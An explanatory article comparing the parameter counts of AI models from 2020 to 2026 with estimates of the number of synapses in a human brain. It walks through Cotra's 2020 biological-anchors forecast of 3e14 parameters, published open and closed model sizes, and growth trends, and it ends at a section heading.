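# How the sizes of frontier AI models compare with brain-scale estimates, 2020–2026

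## Parameters, synapses and why they are compared

Engineers measure the size of an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals, by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People who forecast AI have long looked for a counterpart to parameters in the human brain, and they usually choose the synapse, a connection through which one nerve cell signals to another. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, and no AI model of known size has nearly that many parameters. An influential forecast from 2020 gave 300 trillion parameters as its central estimate for a world-changing AI. In mid-2026, the largest model whose parameters outsiders could download and count had about a hundredth of that number.

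### What a parameter is

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units that multiply and add. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how much the first unit's output affects the second. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) describes an early example, Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, which learned by adjusting its weights according to whether its predictions were accurate.

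A very small network might have two inputs, two middle units and one output unit. Both middle units receive both inputs, which makes four weights. The output unit receives the results of the two middle units, which makes two more. Each of the three units also adds its own constant, called a bias, bringing the total to nine parameters. The network's designer chooses the layout, and training sets the nine values.

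A single unit with two weights of 0.5 and a bias of 0 can show how training adjusts parameters. Suppose the right answer for inputs of 1 and 2 is 3. The unit computes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1.5, which is 1.5 too low. The training procedure then changes each parameter in proportion to the error and to the input that the parameter multiplied. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.15 to 0.65, the second by 0.3 to 0.8, and the bias, whose input counts as 1, from 0 to 0.15. The same inputs now give 0.65 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.15 = 2.4, so the error has fallen from 1.5 to 0.6. The procedure then moves on to the next example.

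With several layers, it becomes harder to work out which weights to change and by how much. Backpropagation, a method from the 1980s, solves this by tracing the error backwards through the network, layer by layer. Language models still learn this way, training on an enormous number of examples to predict the next token (a unit of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word) from the text before it. The number of weights between two layers is the product of their widths, so parameter counts climb quickly as networks widen. Two neighbouring layers of 10,000 units each have 100 million weights between them.

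### Total and active parameters

In the simplest design, every token passes through the whole network. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. For example, eight copies of the nine-parameter network, each with its own parameter values, could be combined with a router, a small set of weights that scores the copies for each input and sends the input to the best two. The router needs one weight per copy for each of the two input values, or 16 in all. The system then has 8 × 9 + 16 = 88 total parameters, but each input uses only 2 × 9 + 16 = 34 of them, called the active parameters. In a real language model, the experts sit inside the layers, and some other parts of each layer run for every token.

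Active parameters largely determine how much computation a model needs to process each token, at roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Total parameters determine how much memory the model takes up and limit how much information it can store.

The total parameter count is the more natural figure to compare with the brain, because a synapse count also includes every connection, even though most are idle at any given instant. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that the average synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 signals per second.

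In scientific notation, 1e12 means a 1 followed by twelve zeros, or a trillion, and 3e14 means 300 trillion. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e12 and 1e14 are two orders of magnitude apart. "Brain scale" here means a parameter count equal to the number of synapses in a human brain, 1e14 to 1e15. A model with 1e13 parameters would be a tenth of brain scale at the low end of that range and a hundredth at the high end.

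### How many synapses a brain has

A nerve cell, or neuron, sends a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre. At the fibre's endings, the pulse can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a very narrow gap and make the next cell more or less likely to fire its own pulse. This junction is called a synapse. The number of neurons in the brain, about 86 billion, is fairly well established, but the number of synapses is less certain. Most of the estimates Carlsmith reviewed fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses for the whole brain.

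Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain. A synapse is less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, is visible only with an electron microscope, and begins to decay soon after death. Researchers therefore estimate the total by counting synapses in small samples and scaling up.

*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) estimated the number of synapses in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the human brain's surface. Researchers took autopsy brains, chose a hemisphere of each at random and divided its neocortex into four regions. They estimated the volume of each region, counted synapses in small blocks of tissue to get a density, and multiplied density by volume. Five young men had an average of 1.64e14 neocortical synapses, with a standard deviation of 17 percent. To check whether the delay between death and preservation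 had affected the count, the researchers also tested brains from a dog, a cow and three pigs. After two days the density had dropped by 3.9 percent, which was not statistically significant.

*Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives a similar total, about 1.5e14 synapses. BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, lists the same figure in its entry *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, as 20 billion neocortical neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each. That entry cites the 2003 paper, so it is not an independent check.

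*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps about one cubic millimetre of cortex in three dimensions, in far more detail than earlier work. Surgeons had removed the tissue from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a diseased area underneath. The team imaged 5,019 slices of it and trained software to find the synapses. The software found just under 150 million, but checks by hand showed that it had missed 11 percent of the excitatory synapses (those that push the next cell towards firing) and 35 percent of the inhibitory ones, and had reported some that did not exist. The corrected total was about 153 million. The fragment is roughly a millionth of a brain, according to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*, so scaling up gives about 1.5e14 synapses for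 the whole brain. This is only a rough check, because it treats the entire brain as if it were this one piece of cortex.

Synapse density differs widely between samples of human cortex. The 2024 map works out at about 0.15 synapses per cubic micrometre. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (Plaza-Alonso, Cano-Astorga and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.41 in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory, and cites values from 0.44 to 0.76 for other cortical areas measured the same way. An older microscopy method had given densities about 30 percent lower than theirs for the entorhinal cortex. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues left out cell bodies and blood vessels, which raises their density a little, but the tissue they counted fills 86 to 96 percent of the volume there, so this explains only a small part of the gap with the 2024 map. It is unclear how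 much of the rest comes from differences in region, person or method. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a computer simulation that assumes 0.66 throughout the cortex, more than four times the density in the 2024 map.

If the neocortex has a volume of about 500 cubic centimetres, a round figure, then a density of 0.15 synapses per cubic micrometre gives roughly 7e13 synapses, and a density of 0.66 gives 3.3e14. The choice of sample and method can therefore change the estimate by a factor of 4.5, which is about half of the disputed order of magnitude on a logarithmic scale.

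Extending estimates from the neocortex to the whole brain can introduce further error. In *Scale of the Human Brain*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, estimates that the whole brain probably has about 1e14 synapses and suspects that a popular figure of 7e14 is mistaken. The popular figure is 100 billion neurons multiplied by 7,000 synapses each, but 7,000 is the average for neurons in the neocortex. Most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and have far fewer synapses.

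There is even some confusion over how to calculate the total number of synapses. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a 2024 estimate of the storage needed to record every synapse, multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and then halves the result, on the grounds that each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. The halving is right only if the per-neuron figure includes both incoming and outgoing connections, which many sources leave unclear.

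Most estimates based on tissue counts fall at the low end, about 1e14 to 3e14 synapses. The upper figure of 1e15 comes from applying the highest per-neuron average to every neuron. It remains in common use, and nobody has ruled it out, but fewer measurements support it.

### The brain as a guide to size

Forecasters care about these numbers largely because of one document. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report titled *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, which an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) calls the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s. The report tries to estimate the year in which an AI project might be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model". A 2022 guide by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains this as a single model that would change the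 world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, once many copies of it were running. Earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had asked when computer hardware would match the brain. A common objection was that hardware is useless without the right software. Cotra's approach accounts for part of that objection, because training produces the software and one can try to estimate how much computation training takes. For evidence about that amount, Cotra turned to the brain as a "proof of concept" that general intelligence is possible with a certain amount of machinery.

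Equating a synapse with a parameter is an assumption that biological evidence has not settled. The two do a similar job. Neuroscientists often summarise a synapse's effect on the next cell as a single number, the synaptic weight. Carlsmith describes how this weight changes with the past activity of the two cells, much as training changes a network's weights. But one number per synapse may leave out much of what a neuron does. According to Quanta Magazine, an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. If that complexity matters for thinking, a faithful copy of a brain would need more parameters than the brain has synapses, and today's models would be even further from brain scale than the plain count suggests.

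However, a faithful copy may not be necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. You can learn from the old bridge that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not how few would do. Carlsmith was writing about operations per second, but the same reasoning applies to parameters. The brain may show that a certain size is enough without showing that anything smaller must fail. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that on at least some tasks the brain is close to maximally efficient and uses most of its resources. For those tasks, the brain's size would be a fair guide to the minimum. For others it might not be, particularly since AI developers have mostly stopped copying biology. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers, the network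 design behind current language models, as notable both for their power and for how little they resemble a brain.

In 2020 it was hard to test whether the brain was a good guide to how large a model needs to be, because no model of any size could do most of what an expert does. It can be tested now, and if models far smaller than a brain do expert work, the brain may have been the wrong guide.

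## How the 2020 forecast arrived at 3e14 parameters

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation a human brain performs, raised that amount to allow for the weaknesses of 2020 AI, and worked out how many parameters a network doing that much computation would probably have. The central figure, 3e14 parameters, falls within the range of synapse counts for a human brain, although it is not itself a synapse count.

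### From the brain's computation to a parameter count

Cotra started from computation because it is easier to compare across different designs than parameter count. She measured it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. Her central estimate for the human brain was about 1e15 FLOP per second.

A computer can run the same model quickly or slowly, so operations per second of clock time are a poor measure of the model itself. Cotra therefore counted operations per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For text, that amount is about three tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra counted as roughly 100 billion subjective seconds.

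Her central estimate was that a transformative model would run on about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the figure for the brain. She set it higher because she judged that the AI designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain's.

To convert operations into parameters, Cotra had to estimate how many operations a network performs per parameter each second. That depends partly on how many operations it performs in one forward pass, a single trip of the data through the network. A simple network uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per pass. Networks that process images use more FLOP per parameter because they apply the same parameters at many places in a picture. Cotra estimated that typical designs use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per pass.

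The parameter count also depends on the number of passes the model makes per second, which engineers can set. Cotra asked how many a model would need to keep pace with a person, and settled on 0.1 to 10. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, so a model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes a second. Human reactions take about 250 milliseconds, or nearer 100 for fighter pilots and the best video game players, which would require 4 to 10 passes a second if each pass produced one action. Cotra also compared parameters to synapses, which she assumed carry a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If the comparison holds, a model should use each parameter about that often.

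Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model running on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would then have between 1e13 (1e16 ÷ 1,000) and 1e17 (1e16 ÷ 0.1) parameters. The midpoint in orders of magnitude is 1e15, or 1e16 divided by 10. Cotra divided by about 30 instead, which gives a somewhat lower figure of 3e14. She reasoned that a model with fewer parameters needs less training data, so researchers would try to get more computation out of each parameter.

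Cotra used synapses as a guide to how often a model should use a parameter, and remarked at the end that the answer was slightly smaller than the brain's synapse count. Synapses also helped set the starting figure, so the closeness of 3e14 to the synapse count is weak evidence that the number is right. Cotra converted a mouse's 1e12 synapses into 1e12 FLOP per second, or one operation per synapse per second. For a human brain, 1e15 FLOP per second works out at 1 to 10 operations per synapse per second. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 30 then gives between a third of a parameter and three parameters per synapse.

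The range of 1e13 to 1e17 holds the 1e16 FLOP figure fixed, although that figure is also very uncertain. To get the final distribution of model sizes, Cotra divided the whole distribution for computation by 30, keeping that ratio fixed for simplicity. She allowed for a transformative model being up to about three orders of magnitude larger or smaller than a brain. The forecast therefore allowed for a model with 3e12 parameters, a hundredth of the central figure, though that size was well away from the middle of the distribution.

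Dividing by 30 also suits some designs better than others. A plain language model does 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 6 FLOP per parameter per subjective second at three tokens per subjective second. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, it would have about 1.7e15 parameters, five times the central figure. A mixture of experts that used a twentieth of its parameters for each token would have 3e16 in total. Cotra mentioned an early mixture of experts, GShard, as an exception to the usual ratio, and the chess computer Deep Blue as a possible exception in the other direction, because it used a lot of computation and had few learned parameters. If the 1e16 FLOP figure were right, today's common designs would therefore raise the parameter estimate. If such models can do transformative work at a far smaller size, the FLOP figure is more likely to be wrong than the ratio.

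### How size drives the cost of training

Cotra needed the parameter count in order to estimate how much data a model would have to train on, and from that the total computation. The formula is:

Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon: how many subjective seconds of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.
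- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants that set how the number of horizons needed for training, K × P^α, grows with the size of the model. Cotra derived them in the second part of the report from theory and from experiments on existing networks, and used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in a worked example.

With α at 0.8, doubling the parameters raises the amount of data by a factor of about 1.7. This exponent was uncertain. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist recalled in an AI Alignment Forum comment that Cotra's distribution for it was broad and gave substantial weight to data growing at least in proportion to model size.

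H is harder to estimate. A model that answers customer service calls can often get useful feedback on a reply within seconds or minutes. But Cotra thought that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and it might take months of practice to show which of two models was the better learner. She thought H could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year.

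The central model has 3e14 parameters (P) and uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second (F). Raising P to the power 0.8 gives 3.8e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14 horizons, or about two per parameter. If each horizon lasts 32 subjective seconds, training takes about 2e16 subjective seconds. Multiplying by F gives a total of about 2e32 FLOP.

If a model has 3e12 parameters, a hundredth as many, and the ratio of computation to parameters stays the same, F also falls by a factor of 100, to 1e14. The number of horizons falls to 1.6e13, and the total comes to about 5e28 FLOP. Training the smaller model therefore takes about 4,000 times less computation, because each second of running it takes 100 times less computation and it needs about 40 times less data.

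| Horizon | H | Training FLOP, 3e14 parameters | Training FLOP, 3e12 parameters | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 5e28 | 1e31 |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 5e31 | 3e34 |
| Long | 1 year | 2e38 | 5e34 | 1e38 |

Cotra's medians are lower than the totals for 3e14 parameters. The medians come from combining the distributions of all the terms, so they need not equal the product of the terms' central values.

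An error in the horizon could change the estimate of training compute even more than an error in model size. Moving from a short horizon to a long one multiplies training compute by a million, while a hundredfold increase in size multiplies it by 4,000. A forecast could be badly wrong about model size and still get training compute roughly right, if it was wrong about the horizon in the opposite direction.

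Cotra gave 65 percent of the probability to estimates that assumed models of about 3e14 parameters, with 20 percent on the short-horizon estimate, 30 percent on the medium and 15 percent on the long. Another 10 percent went to an estimate with a much smaller parameter count, taken from the human genome. Two estimates that make no direct assumption about model size received 15 percent together. One starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the other from the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She reserved the remaining 10 percent for the chance that training would take more computation than any of her estimates implied.

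### The genome anchor

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the paired chemical units that encode genetic instructions. Each pair can take one of four values, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 million bytes. In the genome anchor, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would have about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, or 7.5e8. This is 400,000 times fewer than 3e14.

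The idea is that evolution searched through genomes, which are compact, rather than through all possible settings of a brain's synapses. The genome then directs the growth of a large brain that goes on to learn. If AI researchers could find a similarly compact description, they would have far fewer numbers to set in training.

Cotra kept F, the compute needed to run the resulting model, at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, so each parameter would take part in more than 10 million operations per subjective second. She also assumed a long horizon, between 1 and 32 subjective years, because natural selection acts on a genome only through how an animal's life turns out. Even so, the median training compute came to about 3e33 FLOP, compared with 1e38 for the long-horizon estimate with 3e14 parameters.

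The genome anchor combines few parameters with more computation than a brain. An ordinary language model with few parameters also uses little computation, so it is not an example of this anchor. If such models succeeded, that would count against the estimate of 1e16 FLOP, which Cotra uses with both parameter counts.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build such a compact model. They would have to work out how genes specify a brain, or invent something equally good without that knowledge. Nobody knew whether existing training methods could search effectively through such designs. She argued that if it were easy to get good results from so few parameters, researchers would already have been doing it to save money.

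Cotra also tested the genome anchor on a smaller problem, training a model to learn a new video game as quickly as a person does. For an ordinary network with 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and a one-hour horizon, the formula gives about 2e25 FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. (Her printed calculation has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, apparently by mistake, because the stated answer requires 3e9.) A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so the genome approach would use 7.5e8 parameters. Assuming one hour-long example per parameter, the cost drops below $3 million. Developers could easily have afforded that, yet in 2020 no model could learn a new game that quickly, and Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

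She found it more plausible that the genome's small size indicates how little a model has to learn over long horizons, while the rest of its training could use short ones. On that reading, the genome would be a reason to expect training to take less compute, but the network could still be as large as before.

### The adjustment for the weaknesses of 2020 methods

Every estimate based on 1e16 FLOP includes the tenfold increase over the brain. Cotra called this adjustment "relatively modest" and based it on qualitative considerations about how sophisticated the network designs of 2020 seemed. Cotra also drew on a brief comparison by Paul Christiano of human inventions with their natural counterparts, which found that the inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought the brain's computation per second was more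 like a running cost than a manufacturing cost, which pointed to the smaller range.

David Schneider-Joseph objected to this kind of evidence in a comment on *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In that post, Scott Alexander attributed the forecast's late dates mainly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Alexander reprinted the comment in *Open Thread 422* and asked readers who knew the forecast better whether everyone had missed the point. Schneider-Joseph himself said critics had noticed the point by 2022 at the latest.

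According to Schneider-Joseph, Cotra's starting estimate put AI methods about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included how dialysis machines compare with kidneys, how solar panels compare with leaves, and how much computation a V100, a chip then common in AI, could do per watt. The objection is that most of these have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. Someone making the same comparisons in 2000 or 2040 would get a very similar answer, even though AI algorithms would have changed enormously in between.

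This objection seems right, but it does not establish that the adjustment was too large. A dialysis machine may show that engineers often do worse than evolution, but it cannot show how far behind the brain a particular year's neural networks are. Networks in 2020 could have been further behind than the analogies suggested, in which case the model would need to be even larger.

An estimate of 2.5 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 300, but Cotra's central adjustment was a factor of 10. A factor of 300 would have raised the computation to about 3e17 FLOP per subjective second and the parameter count to about 1e16. The analogies that Schneider-Joseph criticised evidently did not determine the adjustment on their own, and other evidence presumably lowered it.

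A reply in the Astral Codex Ten comments suggests what some of that evidence was. Cotra had also considered how impressive different animals are for their number of neurons, and the commenter hoped this would partly avoid the objection. It should, because comparing a 2020 model with an animal gives some information about 2020 algorithms. By Cotra's reckoning, 2020 models should have been substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which did not seem obviously wrong to her.

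But that comparison is loose. GPT-3 could write fluent English, which no mouse can do, but it could not find food or avoid predators. There is no agreed way to weigh such different abilities, so a judgement that a model is roughly at the level of a bee could easily be off by a factor of ten, which is as large as the adjustment it is supposed to support.

Removing the adjustment lowers F to 1e15 and the parameter count to 3e13, which is still about ten times that of the largest open model of mid-2026. It also cuts training compute by a factor of about 60, because model size enters the formula twice. Better algorithms would not necessarily lower the parameter count further. As nostalgebraist pointed out, it describes a model that uses about as much computation as a brain, however good smaller models become. Cotra treated algorithmic progress after 2020 as a reduction in training compute instead.

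The same steps would yield 3e12 parameters only if the adjustment were reversed, so that AI designs needed a tenth of the brain's computation. Cotra considered an even smaller model, running on 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second with a similar number of parameters. She judged it quite unlikely to be enough, because human engineers would have to find much more efficient designs than natural selection had. She saw no strong reason to expect that, especially given the record of other technologies.

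## Model sizes that developers have published

Most of the large models whose sizes developers have published since 2020 have between 1e11 and 1e12 parameters, a range that Cotra doubted would be enough. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8e12 parameters. The 2020 estimate of 3e14 parameters is about 107 times larger.

### Published counts from 2020 to 2026

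Developers usually give a model's size in a research paper or in a model card, a page of technical details that accompanies the release. Anyone can check the size of an open-weight model by downloading its parameters and counting them. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published the sizes of GPT-3, PaLM and Qwen4-Max but did not release the parameters, so the companies' own statements are the only source for those sizes.

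The last two columns divide 3e14 by each model's total and active parameters.

| Model (developer) | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | 3e14 ÷ total | 3e14 ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| PaLM (Google) | Apr 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | 560 | 560 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 740 | 740 |
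| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 450 | 8,100 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Jul 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 290 | 9,400 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | Dec 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 440 | 7,300 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Feb 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 400 | 7,500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Apr 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 190 | 6,100 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Jul 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 107 | 2,900 |
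| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | Oct 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 300 | 6,100 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Oct 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 107 | 2,900 |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | Nov 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 125 | 4,200 |

Mistral (2025) published both the total and active parameter counts for Large 3. For Large 4, Mistral gives the total, and *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives the active count. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives the total for Qwen4-Max, and *Qwen4-Max* (Stegmüller, 2026) gives the active count. The series that began with GLM-5 had reached GLM-5.3 by October 2026.

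GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 3.1 405B are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so their total and active counts are the same. All the later models in the table are mixtures of experts, whose developers have raised total parameters while keeping active parameters low. Kimi K3, the largest open model of 2026, uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did in 2020, so its active count is further below 3e14.

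Kimi K3's total parameter count, the fairer number to compare with synapses, is well below even the low estimate for a human brain. That estimate, 1e14 synapses, is 36 times as large, and the high estimate, 1e15, is about 360 times as large.

### Where Kimi K3's parameters are

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives enough detail to reconstruct most of the model's parameter count. Of the network's 93 layers, 92 contain 896 experts each, for a total of 82,432. An expert of this type normally consists of three grids of weights. In Kimi K3 each grid measures 3,584 by 3,072, so each expert has about 33 million parameters. Together, the experts have about 2.72 trillion parameters, nearly all of the model's total.

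For each token, a router in each layer picks 16 of the 896 experts. Across 92 layers, with 33 million parameters per expert, that is about 49 billion parameters. The card lists 104 billion active parameters, so the other 55 billion or so must be in parts that run for every token, including two shared experts per layer and the attention components, which bring in information from earlier in the text.

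It is easy to overlook those parts and get the active count wrong. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article published before the parameters were released, estimated that 50 billion were active, half the true figure. The estimate presumably came from multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896, which gives exactly 50 billion.

### The largest open model in December 2026

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-weight model, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), says Kimi models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. The other three months were presumably those between DeepSeek V4 Pro's release in April and Kimi K3's in July.

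No open model larger than Kimi K3 appears to have come out by early December 2026. Mistral Large 4 is about a third the size of Kimi K3. Qwen4-Max is also smaller, and Alibaba has not released its parameters. Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. That model has the same total and active parameter counts as its predecessor, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. Moonshot plans to make its next flagship larger, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

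### The growth trend

The largest parameter count in the table rose from 175 billion for GPT-3 to 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. That is a 16-fold increase in about six years, or a doubling about every 18 months. Reaching a synapse count of 3e14 would require another 107-fold increase, or 6.7 doublings. At the same pace, that would take about ten more years, until around 2036. Models would reach the low synapse count of 1e14 about two years earlier, and 1e15 between two and three years later.

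This is arithmetic, not a forecast. It assumes steady growth, at a rate that depends heavily on which two models one picks. Kimi K3 is 2.7 times the size of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier, and growth at that rate would reach 3e14 parameters in less than five years. Starting from PaLM instead gives about twelve years. Google described the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, in January 2021 and later released its parameters. The largest open model has not doubled in size in the five and a half years since, and growth at that rate would take more than 40 years to reach 3e14. Active parameters decreased from GPT-3 to Kimi K3, so extrapolating from them never reaches 3e14.

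Developers also have no fixed reason to keep making models larger, since they choose a size by weighing what a larger model might do against the cost of training and running it. Moonshot has argued for size in terms close to those of the 2020 forecast. In Cui (2026), *2.8万亿！全球参数最大的开源模型发布*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, a company representative compares parameters to the neural connections in a human brain and says that more of them raise the limit of what a model can do. Yet Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved on Kimi K3 without adding parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned to predict text practises particular kinds of task. Alibaba also kept its flagship the same size. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters*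 (2026) reports 2.4 trillion parameters for the August model, the same total that Qwen4-Max had in November.

Storing 3e14 parameters would not be the main difficulty. Kimi K3 uses about half a byte for most of its parameters, so the model takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes. In the same format, 3e14 parameters would need about 150 terabytes. That would fit in the memory of a little over 500 Nvidia B300 chips, far fewer than large data centres have.

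Training a model with 3e14 parameters would be much harder to pay for. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Kimi Team trained its previous model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is about 15 per parameter. A model with 3e14 parameters is about 290 times larger, so at the same ratio it would need about 290 times as much data. If the same share of its parameters were active, each token would also take about 290 times as much computation, and total training compute would be more than 80,000 times that of Kimi K2. A developer could reduce this by using less data per parameter or making fewer parameters active, but then the model would differ from today's in more than size, and its parameter count would be harder to compare with theirs.

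### M6 and the limits of a raw count

In October 2021, researchers at Alibaba described a version of their M6 model with 10 trillion parameters. It had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and more than three times as many as Kimi K3. If parameter counts had kept growing at the rate from GPT-3 to M6, a model with 300 trillion parameters would have appeared by about the end of 2022.

M6 reached that size with little computing power. The paper *M6-10T* reports that the team trained it within ten days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, which comes to about 5,000 chip-days. Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4, which has a tenth as many parameters, on 4,000 newer and much faster chips for roughly two months, or about 240,000 chip-days.

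The Alibaba team saved computation by training in two stages. In the first, all the layers shared one set of parameters, so the network had relatively few to adjust and learned quickly. The team then gave each layer its own copy of those parameters and continued training, so the copies could diverge. Most of the 10 trillion parameters therefore started as duplicates. A duplicate adds to the count but holds no information of its own until further training changes it, and the whole run lasted only ten days.

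M6 was among the largest models anyone had trained, but it was weak by today's standards, and its training compute limited how much it could learn. As a common rule, training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, with 2 for the forward pass and 4 for tracing the error back and calculating the adjustments. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives about 3e23 FLOP. An Nvidia A100, one of the fastest chips on sale in 2021, could perform at most about 3e14 FLOP per second in the number format usual for training. Even if M6's 512 chips had all been A100s running at full speed for ten days, they would have performed only about 1.4e23 FLOP, less than half of GPT-3's total.

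Even among recent, well-trained models, a larger model can take less compute to train than a smaller one. Kimi K2 has two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, almost the same number as Kimi K2. Llama's training took about 3.8e25 FLOP, nearly 13 times as much as Kimi K2's 3e24, because Llama uses all of its parameters for every token and Kimi K2 uses only some of them.

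A Chinese team came closer still to brain scale in 2022 with BaGuaLu, a system for training very large models on a Sunway supercomputer. The team trained models of 14.5 trillion parameters and reported that the system could train one with 174 trillion, which they compared to the number of synapses in a human brain. The work tested the machine and its software, and did not lead to a useful model of that size. A developer with enough memory can create 1e14 parameters, but giving them useful values takes far more data and computation.

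## What is known of the sizes of closed models

OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 and Google published the size of PaLM, but both keep the sizes of their recent flagship models secret, as Anthropic does for its Claude models. These companies make the strongest models in use, so the comparison with the brain depends heavily on how large their models are.

The best evidence of a closed model's size is what its developer discloses, though an executive's remark is less precise than a technical paper. Leaks and executives' remarks about rivals' models are weaker evidence. They may rest on inside knowledge, but outsiders cannot check them. The weakest evidence is inference from a model's speed and price, which requires many assumptions but no inside knowledge.

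| Model | Total parameters | Basis | 3e14 ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.8 trillion | Leak | 170 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 200 billion | Speed and price | 1,500 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 400 billion | Speed and price | 750 |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 (2025) | 3 trillion | Developer's statement | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 (2026) | 0.5 trillion | Developer's statement | 600 |
| Grok 4.5 (2026) | 1.5 trillion | Developer's statement | 200 |
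| Claude Sonnet (2026) | 1 trillion | Rival's statement | 300 |
| Claude Opus (2026) | 5 trillion | Rival's statement | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.x | 3.6 trillion | Price and training compute | 83 |

### GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion

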